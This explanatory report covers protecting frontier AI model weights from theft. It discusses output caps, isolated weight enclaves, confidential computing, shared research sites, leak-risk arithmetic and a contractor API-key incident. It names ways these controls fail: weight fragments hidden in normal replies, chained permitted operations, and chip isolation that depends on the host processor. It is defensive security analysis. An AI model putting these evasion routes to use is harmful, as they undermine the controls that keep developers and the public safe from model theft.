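If 1,000 researchers share 10 gigabytes a year, each gets 10 megabytes, or about 1.7 million words of plain text. That is plenty for someone who only needs written answers or test scores, but very little for interpretability research. If one layer of the model produces 8,000 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, 10 megabytes would hold that layer's output for only 625 tokens, or about one page of text.

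Researchers would have to do most of their analysis inside the site and take out only their findings. They would also have to change their tools, since the popular ones give users full access to the weights.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is stricter and requires all work that needs the weights, including training and interpretability research, to happen inside a "weight enclave", an isolated network within a single facility. Hardware caps the enclave's output, and the draft bans interactive coding inside it. Every program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs. Researchers used to changing a line of code and rerunning it within a minute might have to wait hours or days for each attempt.

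Under the draft, researchers could work in an office in a city such as San Francisco, connected to the enclave's wider network by encrypted links. This partly answers Thiergart's objection that frontier engineers won't move to the desert. But the office would need the same kind of physical protection as the data center, with guarded double doors, normally no windows, and no phones or other wireless devices. No part of the network may connect to the internet, so a university researcher could not log in from home.

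The single-building rule may also make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Any transfer too large for the output cap would have to be made on encrypted drives. The draft lists this as an open question and invites suggestions.

### Sites that also serve customers

A tight cap on outgoing data is much harder to apply at a data center that serves the public. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post about the work of Rinberg and colleagues, notes that a company can't set the limit below what it needs to send its customers. The post estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day. At that rate, 250 gigabytes could leave in six hours. A reader commenting on the post estimated that a single data center sends out one to ten terabytes a day, and that the size of a leading model is in the same range.

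Compression could help somewhat. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat replies to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. If a company could cut its limit by the same factor, the six hours would become two and a half days. That is still short, but it gives a security team time to notice a problem.

They also tested a much more extreme method, in which a weaker model outside the protected site attempts a problem and then asks a stronger model inside it ten yes-or-no questions. Only ten bits have to leave the site. In one test on school mathematics problems that only the stronger models had solved, the weaker model corrected 23% of its answers this way. But it corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from rechecking its work.

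A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. Checking the replies can reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because a server has to send some output, as *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) acknowledges.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early proposal from February 2024, gave about a 60% chance that compressing and restricting output would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees. A later comment on it was less optimistic because developers had begun to release smaller models. A model with 100 billion weights takes only 50 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Some leading models are still very large, such as the more recent Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion weights, but RAND also warns that output limits may stop working if small models become dangerous.

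A research site should be separate from the data centers that serve customers. A separate site would keep new researchers from adding much risk, but it would not protect the copies of the weights already in those data centers. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a company could meet SL5 and keep serving its models at all.

### Which companies limit output

Anthropic is the clearest public example. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Security systems can block the transfer if an unusual amount of data starts to leave. The company hoped to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to remove a model before someone noticed. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to work out how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect attacks.

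In February 2026, Anthropic said the limits make stealing its "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It gave no rate in either description, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic enforces the limits at the network level, whereas RAND wants hardware to enforce them at SL4. An attacker who controlled the network equipment might be able to raise a limit that exists only in the equipment's settings.

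SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's internal systems refuse internet connections by default and that parts of its infrastructure are entirely offline. For the computing projects it offers to partner countries, OpenAI promises hardware-backed security and continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models. These measures reduce the number of routes by which data can leave, but they don't cap how much can leave through approved routes.

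### Protecting the weights from the host

Limiting how much data can leave a site over the network doesn't stop a technician from walking out with a disk. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that provide its computers. Organizations that share a site all depend on the same technicians and administrators, however careful their own staff are.

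Confidential computing is the main proposal for preventing a site's administrators from accessing the weights. The AI chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. The chip sends the developer a signed record of its identity and the software it is running, which the developer checks before sending any data. RAND says the decryption key should never leave the protected area. An administrator who copied the server's disk or main memory would then get only encrypted data.

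RAND found in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, and the SL5 draft of March 2026 notes that chipmakers still leave such attacks out of their threat models. This gap is serious at a shared site because the host's technicians can open the machines. If everything else works as designed, current chips might remove remote administrators from the count of effective holders, but not people with physical access to the hardware.

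The draft also describes a weakness in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. Someone who defeats the processor's protections may therefore be able to defeat the AI chip's too. Current products also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations. For example, one program might be allowed to copy a block of memory and another to send out results, and together they could send out the weights.

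A proposed design called Ascend-CC removes the reliance on the main processor. Alternatively, a developer could limit the chip to a fixed set of operations that it has checked both individually and in combination. That would avoid waiting years for chipmakers to add new security features, but it would give researchers less freedom to run their own code. Until better hardware arrives, a site has to rely partly on guards and rules. The SL5 draft requires two cleared people in the protected areas at all times and a cleared escort for everyone else.

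### Precedents for remote access

Statistical agencies and health services already let approved researchers analyze confidential records on protected computers, and staff often check the results before release. This is only partly comparable to protecting AI model weights. The agency has to check what each result contains because a single line can reveal a patient's diagnosis. An AI laboratory can rely more on limiting how much output leaves its computers, since a line reveals almost nothing about a trillion weights. Public programs that give researchers computing time are even less comparable, because their users often work with models that anyone can download.

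In a closer precedent, a few of Anthropic's roughly 50,000 contractors used an API key to reach models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, they could do this for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. Anthropic investigated after an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

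None of the contractors took any weights. If all 50,000 had been able to copy them, even a rate of 10 betrayals per million people per year would have meant a 39% annual chance of a leak. Remote access removed nearly all of that risk, but it didn't prevent people from misusing the model.

This case supports the reviewed-functions design much more than the output-limited one. The contractors could only send questions and read answers, whereas researchers who run their own code next to the weights have far more opportunities to look for a flaw.

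### How risk grows at a shared site

Suppose, using invented figures, that a central site has a 3% yearly risk of a leak through its own staff, suppliers and software, however many researchers use it. Its interface also has a 1% chance each year of having a flaw that would let a user take the weights. If it does, each researcher has a 0.1% chance of exploiting the flaw or of losing a login to someone who does. The alternative is to give a copy to one organization for every 50 researchers, with each organization having a 1% yearly risk of a leak.

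| Researchers | One central site | A copy for every 50 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| 5,000 | 4.0% | 63% |

The central site's risk levels off because researchers can exploit a flaw only if one exists. With few researchers, the site is riskier in this example, but it becomes safer once the alternative would need four or more organizations. The comparison assumes that the site replaces other copies. If the developer also keeps its own copy elsewhere, the site's 3% adds to the existing risk.

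A site could also hold models from several developers. Suppose five developers each run a site with a 3% yearly risk of a leak. The chance that at least one site leaks is 14%, compared with 3% if they all share one equally secure site. But if a breach of the shared site exposed all five models, the expected number of models lost would be the same. The chance of losing the most capable model is 3% either way, so sharing is no safer for that model unless the developers use their combined budgets to build a better-protected site. Giving each model its own enclave and encryption keys would make it less likely that one breach exposes them all.

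Relying on a single site also means that a fire, power failure or sabotage could halt everyone's research at once. A second working site would prevent this, but it would need another copy of the weights and another set of staff. An encrypted backup, with the key stored elsewhere, would add less risk of a leak but take longer to bring into use.

The whole arrangement depends on isolation, which a simple mistake can break, as happened in the misconfigured test environment that Anthropic reported. For SL4, RAND recommends that the protected system contain a program that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet, so that the security team finds such a gap before an attacker does.
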